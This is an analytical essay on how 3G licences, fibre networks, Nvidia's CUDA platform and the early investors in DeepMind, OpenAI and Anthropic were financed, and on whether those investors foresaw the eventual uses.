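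Operators expected 3G customers to pay for video calls above all, along with video clips, news and other services. Hutchison launched Britain's first 3G network in March 2003 and promoted video calling. But a video call needs a suitable phone at both ends, so when few people have one, an early buyer can make video calls to few friends and relatives. Customers mostly went on making voice calls and sending text messages, which they could already do on their old phones.

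Two of the six winners of German 3G licences, MobilCom and Quam (a venture of Spain's Telefónica and Finland's Sonera), had effectively given up by the end of 2003. Each had paid about €8.4 billion for its licence, and neither got the money back. Telefónica and Sonera wrote off billions of euros on 3G in 2002.

Smartphones filled the networks. The first iPhone, in 2007, couldn't use 3G. In July 2008, eight years after the auctions, Apple released one that could, along with its App Store, which let outside developers sell programs for the phone. By the end of 2009, the head of the British operator O2 had apologised to customers in London because smartphone traffic had overloaded the network. Apple and the developers had not paid for any of the licences, but they provided much of what made 3G worth buying, as VisiCalc's writers had done for the Apple II.

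At an assumed 7 per cent a year, a debt of £22.5 billion in 2000 would have grown to about £38.7 billion by 2008. By then, eight of the British licences' roughly twenty years had passed. A licence resembles a real option because it gives an operator the right to build a network, but the British government also required winners to cover 80 per cent of the population by the end of 2007. Operators therefore couldn't wait until they knew what customers wanted. Competition between five networks also limited what they could charge once customers did want data.

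Waiting for the next technology was much cheaper. Britain's 2013 auction of spectrum for the faster 4G networks raised £2.4 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction*. That was about a ninth of what operators had paid for 3G, even though the uses of mobile data were well known by then. The two sales offered different spectrum, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that the price of a licence may depend little on the value of its eventual uses.

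### Did the auctions waste the money?

Economists often argue that the auctions mainly moved money from telecoms shareholders and lenders to taxpayers. Overpaying for a licence uses up almost no real resources, because the spectrum is still there and the government has the cash, whereas laying an unnecessary cable uses up labour, glass and ships' time. The British auction cost only £8.1 million to run. The Treasury minister Andrew Smith said in a written answer (Hansard, 2000) that spending less on debt interest would leave more for other public services.

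Critics claimed that the fees left operators without enough money to develop 3G services. The auditors rejected this claim, according to Public Finance's *Whitehalls telecoms auction endorsed by NAO* (2001). In theory, a fee that an operator has already paid should not affect its later decisions. If a network costs 5 to build and will bring in 8, the operator should build it whether the licence cost 1 or 10. In *Some Observations on the British and German 3G Telecom Auctions*, Klemperer also thinks the British outcome was probably efficient.

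But this argument holds only if the operator can still raise money. Suppose an operator owes 10 for its licence and has other assets worth 6. If it builds the network, its assets will be worth 14. The old lenders have first claim to 10 of that, which leaves 4 for anyone who lends the 5 needed for construction. Nobody will lend on those terms, even though the network would add 8 in value and cost only 5. Economists call this debt overhang.

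Some large European companies were in a similar position. Caslon, an Australian consultancy, reports that Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom responded to their very large debts by refinancing, selling new shares and sharply reducing investment. Both had also borrowed to buy other companies, so the licence fees caused only part of the debt. The auctions wasted few resources, but the debt may have delayed some useful investment.

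### Did cheap fibre make later services possible?

Many people argue that the fibre boom benefited society because later internet companies could use the leftover cables cheaply. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* claims that buyers made the fibre part of the networks that businesses now depend on.

Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reported about a decade after the crash that much of the old capacity was still unused, though nobody knew how much. Yet companies had installed 19 million miles of new fibre in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000. Much of the old fibre ran between major cities, but new customers needed connections to particular buildings and mobile masts. By then, companies mostly built to meet a definite business need instead of hoping customers would come.

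Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried data because better fibre soon came on the market. But builders had often laid four ducts and put fibre in only one, and some companies later pulled newer fibre through the empty ducts. In NANOG's *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, one engineer who replied to him knew of a large city that was abandoning its old fibre, while another thought that most long-distance fibre was of a standard type that should still work with modern equipment. These are individual recollections, and Odlyzko asked for solid data from even one large carrier.

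Some of what the boom built remained useful for decades, particularly the routes and ducts, which last much longer than AI chips. Low prices for long-distance capacity must also have helped companies that sent large amounts of data. But without the boom, carriers could have added fibre as traffic grew, using better glass and spending far less on cables that nobody needed. Later services also required fast home connections. In 2002, a company that wanted to sell online video could rent a link between cities for very little, but most of its potential customers still had slow connections at home.

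## Nvidia's programmable graphics chips

Nvidia, an American company founded in 1993, became known for chips that draw the images in video games. From 2006 it also let programmers use the chips for other calculations, and looked for customers among oil companies, scientists and banks. The most valuable use turned out to be neural networks, which university researchers had tried on ordinary game cards. Nvidia could afford to wait for that use because it earned money from graphics chips, while many of the fibre companies had relied on borrowed money.

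### Why a graphics chip suits a neural network

A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about 2 million pixels, and a game must calculate the colour of each one many times a second. The calculation is much the same for every pixel and rarely depends on another pixel's result, so a graphics chip has many simple processors that work at the same time. A computer's central processor has a few fast ones, which suit tasks that must be done in order.

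A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numbers called weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. With inputs of 3 and 5 and weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the sum is 0.6 + 2.0, or 2.6. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each requires a million multiplications, but no neuron's sum in the layer depends on another's, so a chip can compute all 1,000 sums at once. Mathematicians call this calculation multiplying by a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. Games use the same arithmetic to rotate and move objects.

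Before CUDA, programmers using graphics chips for science usually had to write their calculations as drawing tasks. In November 2006 Nvidia (2006) announced CUDA, which included what Nvidia called the first compiler for graphics chips that accepted C, a common programming language. A programmer could now write instructions for one piece of data, and the chip would apply them to thousands of pieces in parallel. According to Nvidia, the same program would adapt to chips with more or fewer processors, so programmers would not have to rewrite it for each new card.

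The Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reports that the first cards that could run CUDA cost $449 and $599 and were initially aimed at "hardcore gamers". Nvidia soon included CUDA in the standard driver for its cards, according to its *Download The CUDA Production Release*. Anyone who had bought a recent card for games could therefore also use it for parallel computing.

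### The uses Nvidia expected

In February 2007 Nvidia recommended its chips for processing seismic data in oil and gas exploration, for bioscience and for financial modelling (Nvidia, 2007). That June it launched Tesla, a line of processors for scientific and technical computing. The announcement quoted a software company that expected Tesla to help find huge oil reserves, and a University of Illinois programmer who expected some programs to run 100 times faster.

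A technical brief from Nvidia listed seven kinds of work that suited Tesla. The first five were seismic simulation, computational biology, option pricing risk, medical imaging and pattern recognition. Pattern recognition was close to the chips' eventual use in neural networks, but many other methods can also recognise patterns, and the list did not single out neural networks. *NVIDIA announces Tesla* (Modha, 2007) noted that the highlighted applications also included simulations of neurons by a company called Evolved Machines.

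Some of the expected uses worked well. Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to regulators, states that a program used in drug research ran up to 50 times faster with CUDA, and that a European investment bank had cut the electricity used for some of its calculations almost 200-fold. More than 300 universities were teaching CUDA. But Tesla was still a small business. Its whole division, which also sold graphics products for professional workstations, brought in $510 million that year, or 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

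CUDA was also only one of Nvidia's bets. In its review of the year to January 2012, Nvidia celebrated that sales of Tegra, its chip for phones and tablets, had risen more than 400 per cent to $360 million. AlexNet, the neural network that changed the company's prospects, appeared eight months after that year ended.

### What CUDA cost, and how shareholders responded

Nvidia had been investing in general computing on graphics chips since 2004 as a "strategic move", according to company slides by Baratault (2008). Nvidia's accounts don't separate the cost of CUDA from other research, but they show how the company's finances changed after CUDA launched. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the products sold.

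| Financial year ending in January | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $4.10 billion | 45.6% | $692 million | $798 million |
| 2009 | $3.42 billion | 34.3% | $856 million | −$30 million |
| 2010 | $3.33 billion | 35.4% | $909 million | −$68 million |

Jensen Huang, a co-founder who ran the company until 2026, blames CUDA for much of the damage. In an interview recorded in March 2026 for the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*), he recalled that putting CUDA on every GeForce game card raised the chips' cost by 50 per cent when Nvidia's gross margin was 35 per cent. Gamers would not pay extra for it. He remembered the company's market value falling to about $1.5 billion.

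These are memories from nearly twenty years later, and the filings don't match them well. If a chip sells for 100 and costs 65, a 50 per cent increase in cost takes it to 97.5 and leaves a margin of 2.5 per cent. Nvidia's overall margin was never close to that in these years, and it was 45.6 per cent in the first full financial year after the CUDA cards went on sale. Nvidia's lowest share price in the two years to January 2010 was $5.75, which valued the company at roughly $3 billion.

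In its filing, Nvidia gave other reasons for the fall in its margin in the year to January 2009. A charge for repairing notebook chips with weak packaging material lowered the margin by about 6 percentage points. The company also had too much inventory, and competition pushed down prices. CUDA may still have raised the cost of each chip, but the accounts do not show by how much. The increase in research spending is also an imperfect guide to CUDA's cost, since it covered mobile chips and ordinary graphics too, and about $90 million of the 2010 figure came from buying back employees' stock options.

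Nvidia kept investing in CUDA through the recession. It cut about 360 jobs, or 6.5 per cent of its workforce, to free money for what it called strategic growth areas. In that year's results, Huang said he wanted to save cash while protecting important projects, and he named CUDA, game physics, 3D displays and mobile computing.

Shareholders did not obviously punish the company for launching CUDA. From January 2007, soon after the launch, to January 2008, Nvidia's shares rose by 19 per cent while an index of American chip companies fell by 7 per cent. Over the next year the shares fell by 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the index. Someone who bought shares in January 2007 had lost 27 per cent by January 2010. But the complaints at the time were about other things. Fortt (2008) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang's chip shot* that Intel, a much larger chipmaker, had rattled investors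 by implying that Nvidia's chips were becoming obsolete. Shareholders also sued over the packaging defect.

### How researchers found the decisive use

Researchers were already trying neural networks on graphics chips when CUDA appeared. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, four times as fast on a graphics chip as on a central processor. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues used a GeForce card to train a network with 100 million weights up to 70 times as fast as on a central processor. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, reported a 60-fold speedup, and by September 2012 their network had won four image-recognition competitions. The speedups are hard to compare because each team used different networks and equipment.

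Most computer-vision researchers were not convinced. They usually designed by hand the features a program should look for, such as edges and corners, and only a minority thought a network could learn them from data. In 2011 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto asked colleagues what would change their minds. Jitendra Malik, a sceptic, eventually suggested the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had spent years building the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest, which was far larger than earlier collections.

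Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's students, persuaded another, Alex Krizhevsky, to enter. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA software for training networks on small images. His new network, later called AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million weights. He trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards, which had cost about $500 each at launch. The network didn't fit in one card's memory, so he split it between the two.

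Training on 1.2 million images took five to six days. If a central processor had needed 60 times as long, as in Cireșan's comparison, one run would have taken most of a year. Krizhevsky spent much of 2012 adjusting the network's settings and retraining it, which would have been impractical at that speed.

The contest allowed five guesses for each image. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, so it required more computing than a single six-day run.

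Like VisiCalc's creators, Krizhevsky built on a product that was already on sale. He didn't have to tell Nvidia what he wanted or persuade anyone to build a special machine. But he also needed Li's photographs and a type of network that other researchers had been developing since the 1980s, and Nvidia had no control over either.

### From game cards to data centres

AlexNet's success led many more researchers to train neural networks on graphics chips. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made neural-network routines for CUDA. Huang recalls spending a long time preparing the board and staff before announcing that the company would go "all in on deep learning", the use of networks with many layers. This is also a later account, and Huang has a good reason to make the change sound deliberate. Nvidia has since designed whole racks of equipment for running language models.

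The data-centre business grew much larger than the rest of the company, and its growth sped up during the current wave of AI construction. The 2024 figures below are estimates based on the growth rates that Nvidia published a year later.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Total revenue | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about $31 billion | about $35 billion | 88% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $57.0 billion | 90% |
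| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $96.2 billion | 93% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion | 93% |

The July figures come from Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026). In the October 2026 quarter, gross margin was 74.8 per cent and net profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). By contrast, more than five years after unveiling CUDA, Nvidia had revenue of $4.0 billion for the whole year to January 2012, slightly less than it had four years earlier.

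### Paying for a platform from game sales

Nvidia could fund CUDA without asking venture investors. Sequoia Capital had invested $1 million in the company in 1993, Huang recalled in Citadel Securities' *Nvidias Jensen Huang on AI the Next Frontier of Growth* (2025), and its shares had been publicly traded since 1999. Even in its two loss-making years, its operations generated net cash, $249 million in the first and $488 million in the second. In 2011, Intel also agreed to pay the company $1.5 billion in licence fees over six years, according to Nvidia.

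An independent company with the same idea would have faced the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe. Suppose it had to raise money once a year for six years, roughly the time from CUDA's launch to AlexNet, with an 80 per cent chance of success each time. Even with equally good technology, it would have had a 26 per cent chance of lasting until AlexNet.

The game business also made the experiment cheaper. Suppose a new parallel processor costs 100 to develop from scratch, while adding the same abilities to an existing game chip costs 20. If a successful use outside games would bring in 120, a company starting from scratch needs at least a five in six chance of finding one to break even, while the game chip's maker needs only one in six. Game sales had already paid for most of the chip's design and put the chip in the hands of people who might find another use for it.

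Shareholders still bore the cost, since Nvidia could have paid them the money instead. They could sell their shares, but they couldn't withdraw funding from CUDA alone. Huang says he had to explain to the board that CUDA would reduce margins, so he did have to persuade some people. Nvidia's patience looks wise because someone found a use for CUDA, but a company with this much freedom can also keep a hopeless project going for years.

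### Foresight and luck

Nvidia's rivals had similar ideas and some of the same advantages. AMD bought the graphics company ATI in 2006, and Thomas (2007), in *Nvidia joins GPGPU race*, reported a widespread belief that general computing on graphics chips was one of the main reasons. ATI and AMD sold their own processors for such computing, called FireStream, from 2006. Like Nvidia, AMD earned money from game cards, but it discontinued FireStream in 2012, the year of AlexNet. Intel planned a competing chip called Larrabee but cancelled it as a graphics product before its release. In 2008 OptiTex, which used CUDA to simulate the movement of clothes, told Fortt that it was also watching Larrabee, so at least one of Nvidia's early users was not yet committed to it.

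So income from games cannot by itself explain why Nvidia succeeded. Huang attributes the success to developers choosing the platform that most people already have. He says this is why Nvidia put CUDA on every GeForce card, taught it at universities and expected that "eventually something amazing will happen." The AlexNet story supports him, because Krizhevsky used game cards and already knew CUDA. Records from the time also show that Nvidia deliberately aimed at many fields whose calculations could run in parallel, which gave it more chances of success than designing a chip only for oil exploration would have.

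Luck probably determined the size of Nvidia's reward. The company didn't create ImageNet, and its marketing gave no sign that it expected neural networks to matter more than seismic data. If neural networks had remained a minority interest, CUDA might still have been a useful scientific product with sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Huang now says he was convinced of the outcome in advance, but the people behind FireStream and Larrabee may have felt just as sure.

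## The first investors in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic raised their first money before they had products to sell. Many of their backers had reasons besides profit. Some wanted influence over a technology they feared, while Microsoft wanted customers for its cloud business and a way to catch up with Google. Microsoft paid in instalments and committed most of the money only after ChatGPT became popular.

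### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Few investors took that aim seriously, so Hassabis and Legg approached Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, at a conference on the future of AI. Thiel and his venture firm, Founders Fund, reportedly provided about £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

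Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, also invested in the company and advised it. He worried that advanced AI could be dangerous, and has said that he invests in AI laboratories partly to have a voice on safety. According to Merchant's *AI Generated Business* (2024), Elon Musk invested $5 million after Hassabis described the risks of AI to him in 2012. Musk said in a 2014 television interview that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return.

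Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, though reports of the price differ. DeepMind had shown that one program could learn to play several old Atari games, but it had no important product. Google was mainly paying for researchers, so the early investors could profit before anyone had found an application. Musk had tried to talk Hassabis out of selling to Google. Musk's shares entitled him to part of the proceeds but gave him little say over who would control the research.

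### OpenAI's donors

In July 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, invited Musk and several AI researchers to dinner to discuss a rival laboratory. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that they feared Google would monopolise AGI through DeepMind. That December they announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. The donors included Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business.

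OpenAI received only a fraction of the pledged money, about $130 million by its own count. Musk gave $38 million of it, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. These were donations, so the donors received no shares.

OpenAI soon needed much more money. Its computing bills reached tens of millions of dollars, and it paid Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, $1.9 million a year. Altman later wrote that OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla or taking control of it himself. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

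### A company with capped returns

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors but remained under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

If the $10 million stake also carried a right to 1 per cent of the company's profits, the investor and the nonprofit would divide that 1 per cent as follows.

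| Total profits paid out | 1 per cent share | To the investor | To the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | 0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Capping returns at 100 times the investment limits the gains from the rare, enormous successes on which average venture returns can depend. Suppose an investor thinks OpenAI has a 1 in 500 chance of returning 1,000 times the money and will otherwise return nothing. The $10 million stake would be worth $20 million on average without the cap, but only $2 million with it. Under the cap, an investor who will either receive the maximum or lose everything needs at least a 1 per cent chance of success to break even on average.

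OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that these had fallen to single-digit multiples of the investment, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post. With a cap of nine times the investment, an investor would need at least an 11 per cent chance of reaching it to break even on average, if the investment otherwise returned nothing.

OpenAI's first investors included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures. They had to sign agreements putting OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI has also told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

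In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He replied that it had never made any revenue, had no current plans to, and had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue". OpenAI had made a soft promise to investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he meant it. His answer matched the plan OpenAI had published that March, to concentrate on research and work out how to provide a return only after creating safe AGI.

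### Why Microsoft invested the first $1 billion

Microsoft first dealt with OpenAI as a customer of Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power. In 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI's business from Amazon's cloud service by offering $50 million of computing over three years, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the early discounts were a loss leader that Microsoft hoped would help its marketing, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

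In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for far more computing to train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the publicity would help Azure but not enough to justify the cost, and OpenAI went to Google instead. In January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable graphics chips. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

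Scott changed his mind because of language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can produce text. In June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, admitting that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI and Google's laboratories when they were competing to win games (*Thoughts on OpenAI*, Internal Tech Emails, 2024). He wrote that they had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google, he became "very, very worried".

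Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. Nadella recalled in an interview that Gates had told him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). Nadella needed the board's approval, but he said it was not hard to convince people that the field was important. He also said he had not expected anything like a hundredfold return. This account is Nadella's own and makes him look good, although he also testified in a deposition that Gates had preferred in-house work.

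Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more by selling it computing than from OpenAI's profits. She also thought the cap on returns was too high to matter much.

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to add a second billion. It also received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. Because Microsoft had provided 85 per cent of the investors' money, it could in effect veto major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure.

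### If no application had appeared

If OpenAI had spent the $1 billion without finding a use for its models, Microsoft's claim on its profits would have been worthless. The investment might still have cost Microsoft less than $1 billion, because OpenAI would spend part of it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some later reports described much of the first billion as Azure credits. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) called it a cash investment but noted that some of it might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases.

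Investing computing credits in OpenAI can cost Microsoft the same as investing cash that OpenAI then spends on Microsoft's computing. Suppose OpenAI uses computing priced at $500 million, which costs Microsoft $300 million to provide. If Microsoft invests $1 billion in cash and OpenAI spends half of it on the computing, Microsoft's net cost is $1 billion − $500 million + $300 million, or $800 million. If Microsoft invests $500 million in cash and $500 million in credits, its cost is $500 million + $300 million, which is also $800 million.

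The real cost is higher if Microsoft had other good uses for the same computers. Nadella testified at the trial in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire.

Even if OpenAI's work had led to no application, Microsoft would have learned how to build and run very large computers for AI. Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform, said in 2023 that meeting OpenAI's demands had led to improvements for all Azure customers. Microsoft would also have gained publicity and a close view of research in which it was behind Google. Its executives had declined to pay much for publicity in 2017 and 2018, so these benefits alone would probably not have justified $1 billion. But Microsoft could afford to lose the investment, which was about 2.5 per cent of its $39 billion profit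 in the year to June 2019.

### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI soon stopped waiting for AGI to solve its revenue problem. In 2020 it completed GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it to continue a piece of text, so a user could set it a task by writing the beginning. If someone typed three customer reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", and then a fourth with no label, GPT-3 would usually add a sensible label. It could also translate a sentence or draft an email without further training.

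In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected customers access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send text to GPT-3 over the internet and receive text back. OpenAI invited customers to try it on almost any task in English and did not choose an industry to serve first.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. The income would help pay for its research. Small companies could use a model that they could not afford to run themselves. OpenAI also could not predict how people would use the model, so it wanted to be able to cut off anyone who misused it. Former employees told Kahn that OpenAI also kept its models private to protect its intellectual property and revenue.

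As in Bresnahan's model, the launch made it easier for outsiders to find uses. A lawyer or a game designer could try an idea on GPT-3 without first explaining it to OpenAI. OpenAI could also learn from its customers more directly than Apple or Nvidia had, because the customers' requests went through OpenAI's own system.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company had no idea writing software would be one of GPT-3's most popular uses until it saw people doing it. OpenAI had mainly feared that people would misuse the model for political disinformation, but the most common abuse was advertising spam. Critics compared releasing models to learn how people would use them to handing out loaded guns to see whether people would shoot each other.

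OpenAI learned from the API what people wanted to do with its models, but the API did not quickly pay for the research. Kahn saw documents that projected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022. Gates was right that OpenAI would burn through money, though Microsoft's investment later became very valuable.

### Microsoft's later instalments

Microsoft eventually promised OpenAI about $13 billion, in three main instalments.

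| Date | Amount | What Microsoft had seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Research results, but no revenue |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Nine months of customers using GPT-3 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Eight weeks of ChatGPT, OpenAI's popular chatbot |

More than three quarters of the money therefore came after ChatGPT launched. But the two companies had started negotiating the last instalment in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI was still developing the chatbot.

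This was staged financing, although the revenue target that OpenAI's staff had in mind was not decisive. According to Murati's notes from 2022, Altman told employees that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. With projected revenue of under $30 million, OpenAI seems to have fallen far short, unless the target counted revenue differently, but Microsoft invested anyway. ChatGPT had attracted millions of users, and OpenAI had not yet started charging them, so the earlier target was a poor measure of what the company might now be worth.

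Microsoft was also becoming dependent on OpenAI. In April 2022, as it prepared to invest more, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had used Microsoft's operating system in its personal computer, and Microsoft later earned much more from the personal computer industry than IBM did. Nadella therefore wanted Microsoft to have access to OpenAI's intellectual property and to continue developing its own skills.

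Under the 2023 terms that Kahn described, once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would receive 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49 per cent until it had made a profit of $92 billion. OpenAI would have to make about $205 billion in profit (13 ÷ 0.75 + 92 ÷ 0.49) for Microsoft to reach that limit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the $92 billion figure appeared in Microsoft's planning documents in early 2023. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

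In October 2025 Microsoft exchanged its capped share of OpenAI's profits for a 27 per cent stake in the restructured company. The stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had promised to invest. Microsoft gave up its first claim on OpenAI's new cloud business, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The $135 billion figure is based on a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI. During the negotiations, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. At those values, a 27 per cent stake would be worth between $33 billion and $95 billion. Both banks' clients had an interest in the valuation, since Microsoft could argue that its capped claim was worth a larger share of a less valuable company.

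Microsoft's accounts don't record a tenfold gain either. Its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) gives net losses on OpenAI of $1.5 billion in the financial year 2024 and $4.8 billion in 2025, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in 2026, mostly from the restructuring. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the promised $13 billion, and new investment from others had reduced its stake to about 25 per cent.

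Hood was right that OpenAI would become a large Azure customer. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including payments under a revenue-sharing agreement. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11 per cent of its total revenue. But these figures don't subtract what Microsoft has to pay for the data centres that serve OpenAI.

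Microsoft is also exposed if its customer OpenAI does badly. In December 2026, Microsoft's shares fell more than 3 per cent after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled below its internal target (International Business Times, *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*, 2026).

### Did talk of AGI replace a business plan?

Merchant argues that OpenAI used the promise of AGI in place of a business plan. After years of low interest rates, investors were used to funding ambitious companies without reliable profits. He finds that OpenAI talked about AGI most at important moments in its fundraising. It centred its 2018 charter on AGI, the year before it created the capped-profit company, and put the term in the headline announcing Microsoft's $1 billion investment. In his view, the idea of an all-powerful AI also attracted business customers who hoped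 to save on labour. He thinks this marketing worked whether or not the founders believed what they said.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, so customers clearly found the technology worth paying for. But this doesn't show that OpenAI had a plan for earning revenue in 2019, when Altman openly said it had none. The revenue also came from products that people developed and sold in the usual way, without a finished AGI to advise them.

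Microsoft's emails are better evidence of what persuaded OpenAI's largest investor. Scott wrote about language models and Google's lead in the technology, while Hood calculated the benefit to Azure. Neither argument required Microsoft to believe that AGI was close. But the emails are only a selection, which Musk's lawyers chose to support his case.

### Anthropic and FTX

In 2021 about a dozen OpenAI researchers and other staff left to found Anthropic. Former employees told Kahn that OpenAI's growing commercial focus was one reason. Anthropic raised $124 million that May in a round led by Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Anthropic described itself as a safety and research company, and said it would use the money for research on more reliable general AI systems.

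In April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million, which it planned to spend on large-scale experiments in AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about the dangers of AI. FTX paid $500 million for a stake of about 8 per cent. Unchained dates the purchase to 2021, before Anthropic announced the round.

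FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. An investment in an AI laboratory might take a decade to pay off. Even if Bankman-Fried was right about Anthropic, FTX could not wait that long, because its customers could ask for their money back at any time.

In March 2024 the managers of FTX's bankruptcy agreed to sell two thirds of its stake in Anthropic for $884 million, about 2.7 times the roughly $333 million FTX had paid for those shares. The largest buyer was a company linked to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in the United Arab Emirates. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares, according to BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million*. The managers sold the rest later that year for about $450 million. The money helped to repay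 FTX's creditors, but the new owners received most of the shares' later gain in value.

### What the investors wanted

These investors wanted different things, and some could have got part of what they wanted even if nobody had found an application.

| Motive | Example | Possible gain without an application |
|---|---|---|
| Financial return | Khosla Ventures in OpenAI | None, unless another company bought the laboratory |
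| Safety | Tallinn in DeepMind and Anthropic | Some influence over the research |
| Talent | Google buying DeepMind | Researchers who could work on Google's own problems |
| Cloud customers | Microsoft in OpenAI | Publicity and experience with large AI systems |

An investor who wants something besides profit can reasonably accept a poor financial bet. Suppose a $10 million stake will return $6 million on average. Someone who only wants to make money should refuse it, but someone who would gladly donate $5 million for a voice on AI safety should accept, because the expected loss is only $4 million. The early investments therefore don't show that the investors foresaw large profits.

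People's stated motives may also be incomplete. Musk said he was worried about safety, but Merchant cites Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance and others who thought he was also jealous of Google's lead in AI.

### Investors who declined and laboratories that failed

Nadella testified that other potential investors had turned OpenAI down before Microsoft backed it, according to Quartz (2026). He was defending Microsoft in court and had good reason to emphasise the risk it had taken. But Microsoft's own refusals in 2017 and 2018 show that well-informed people could find OpenAI unconvincing.

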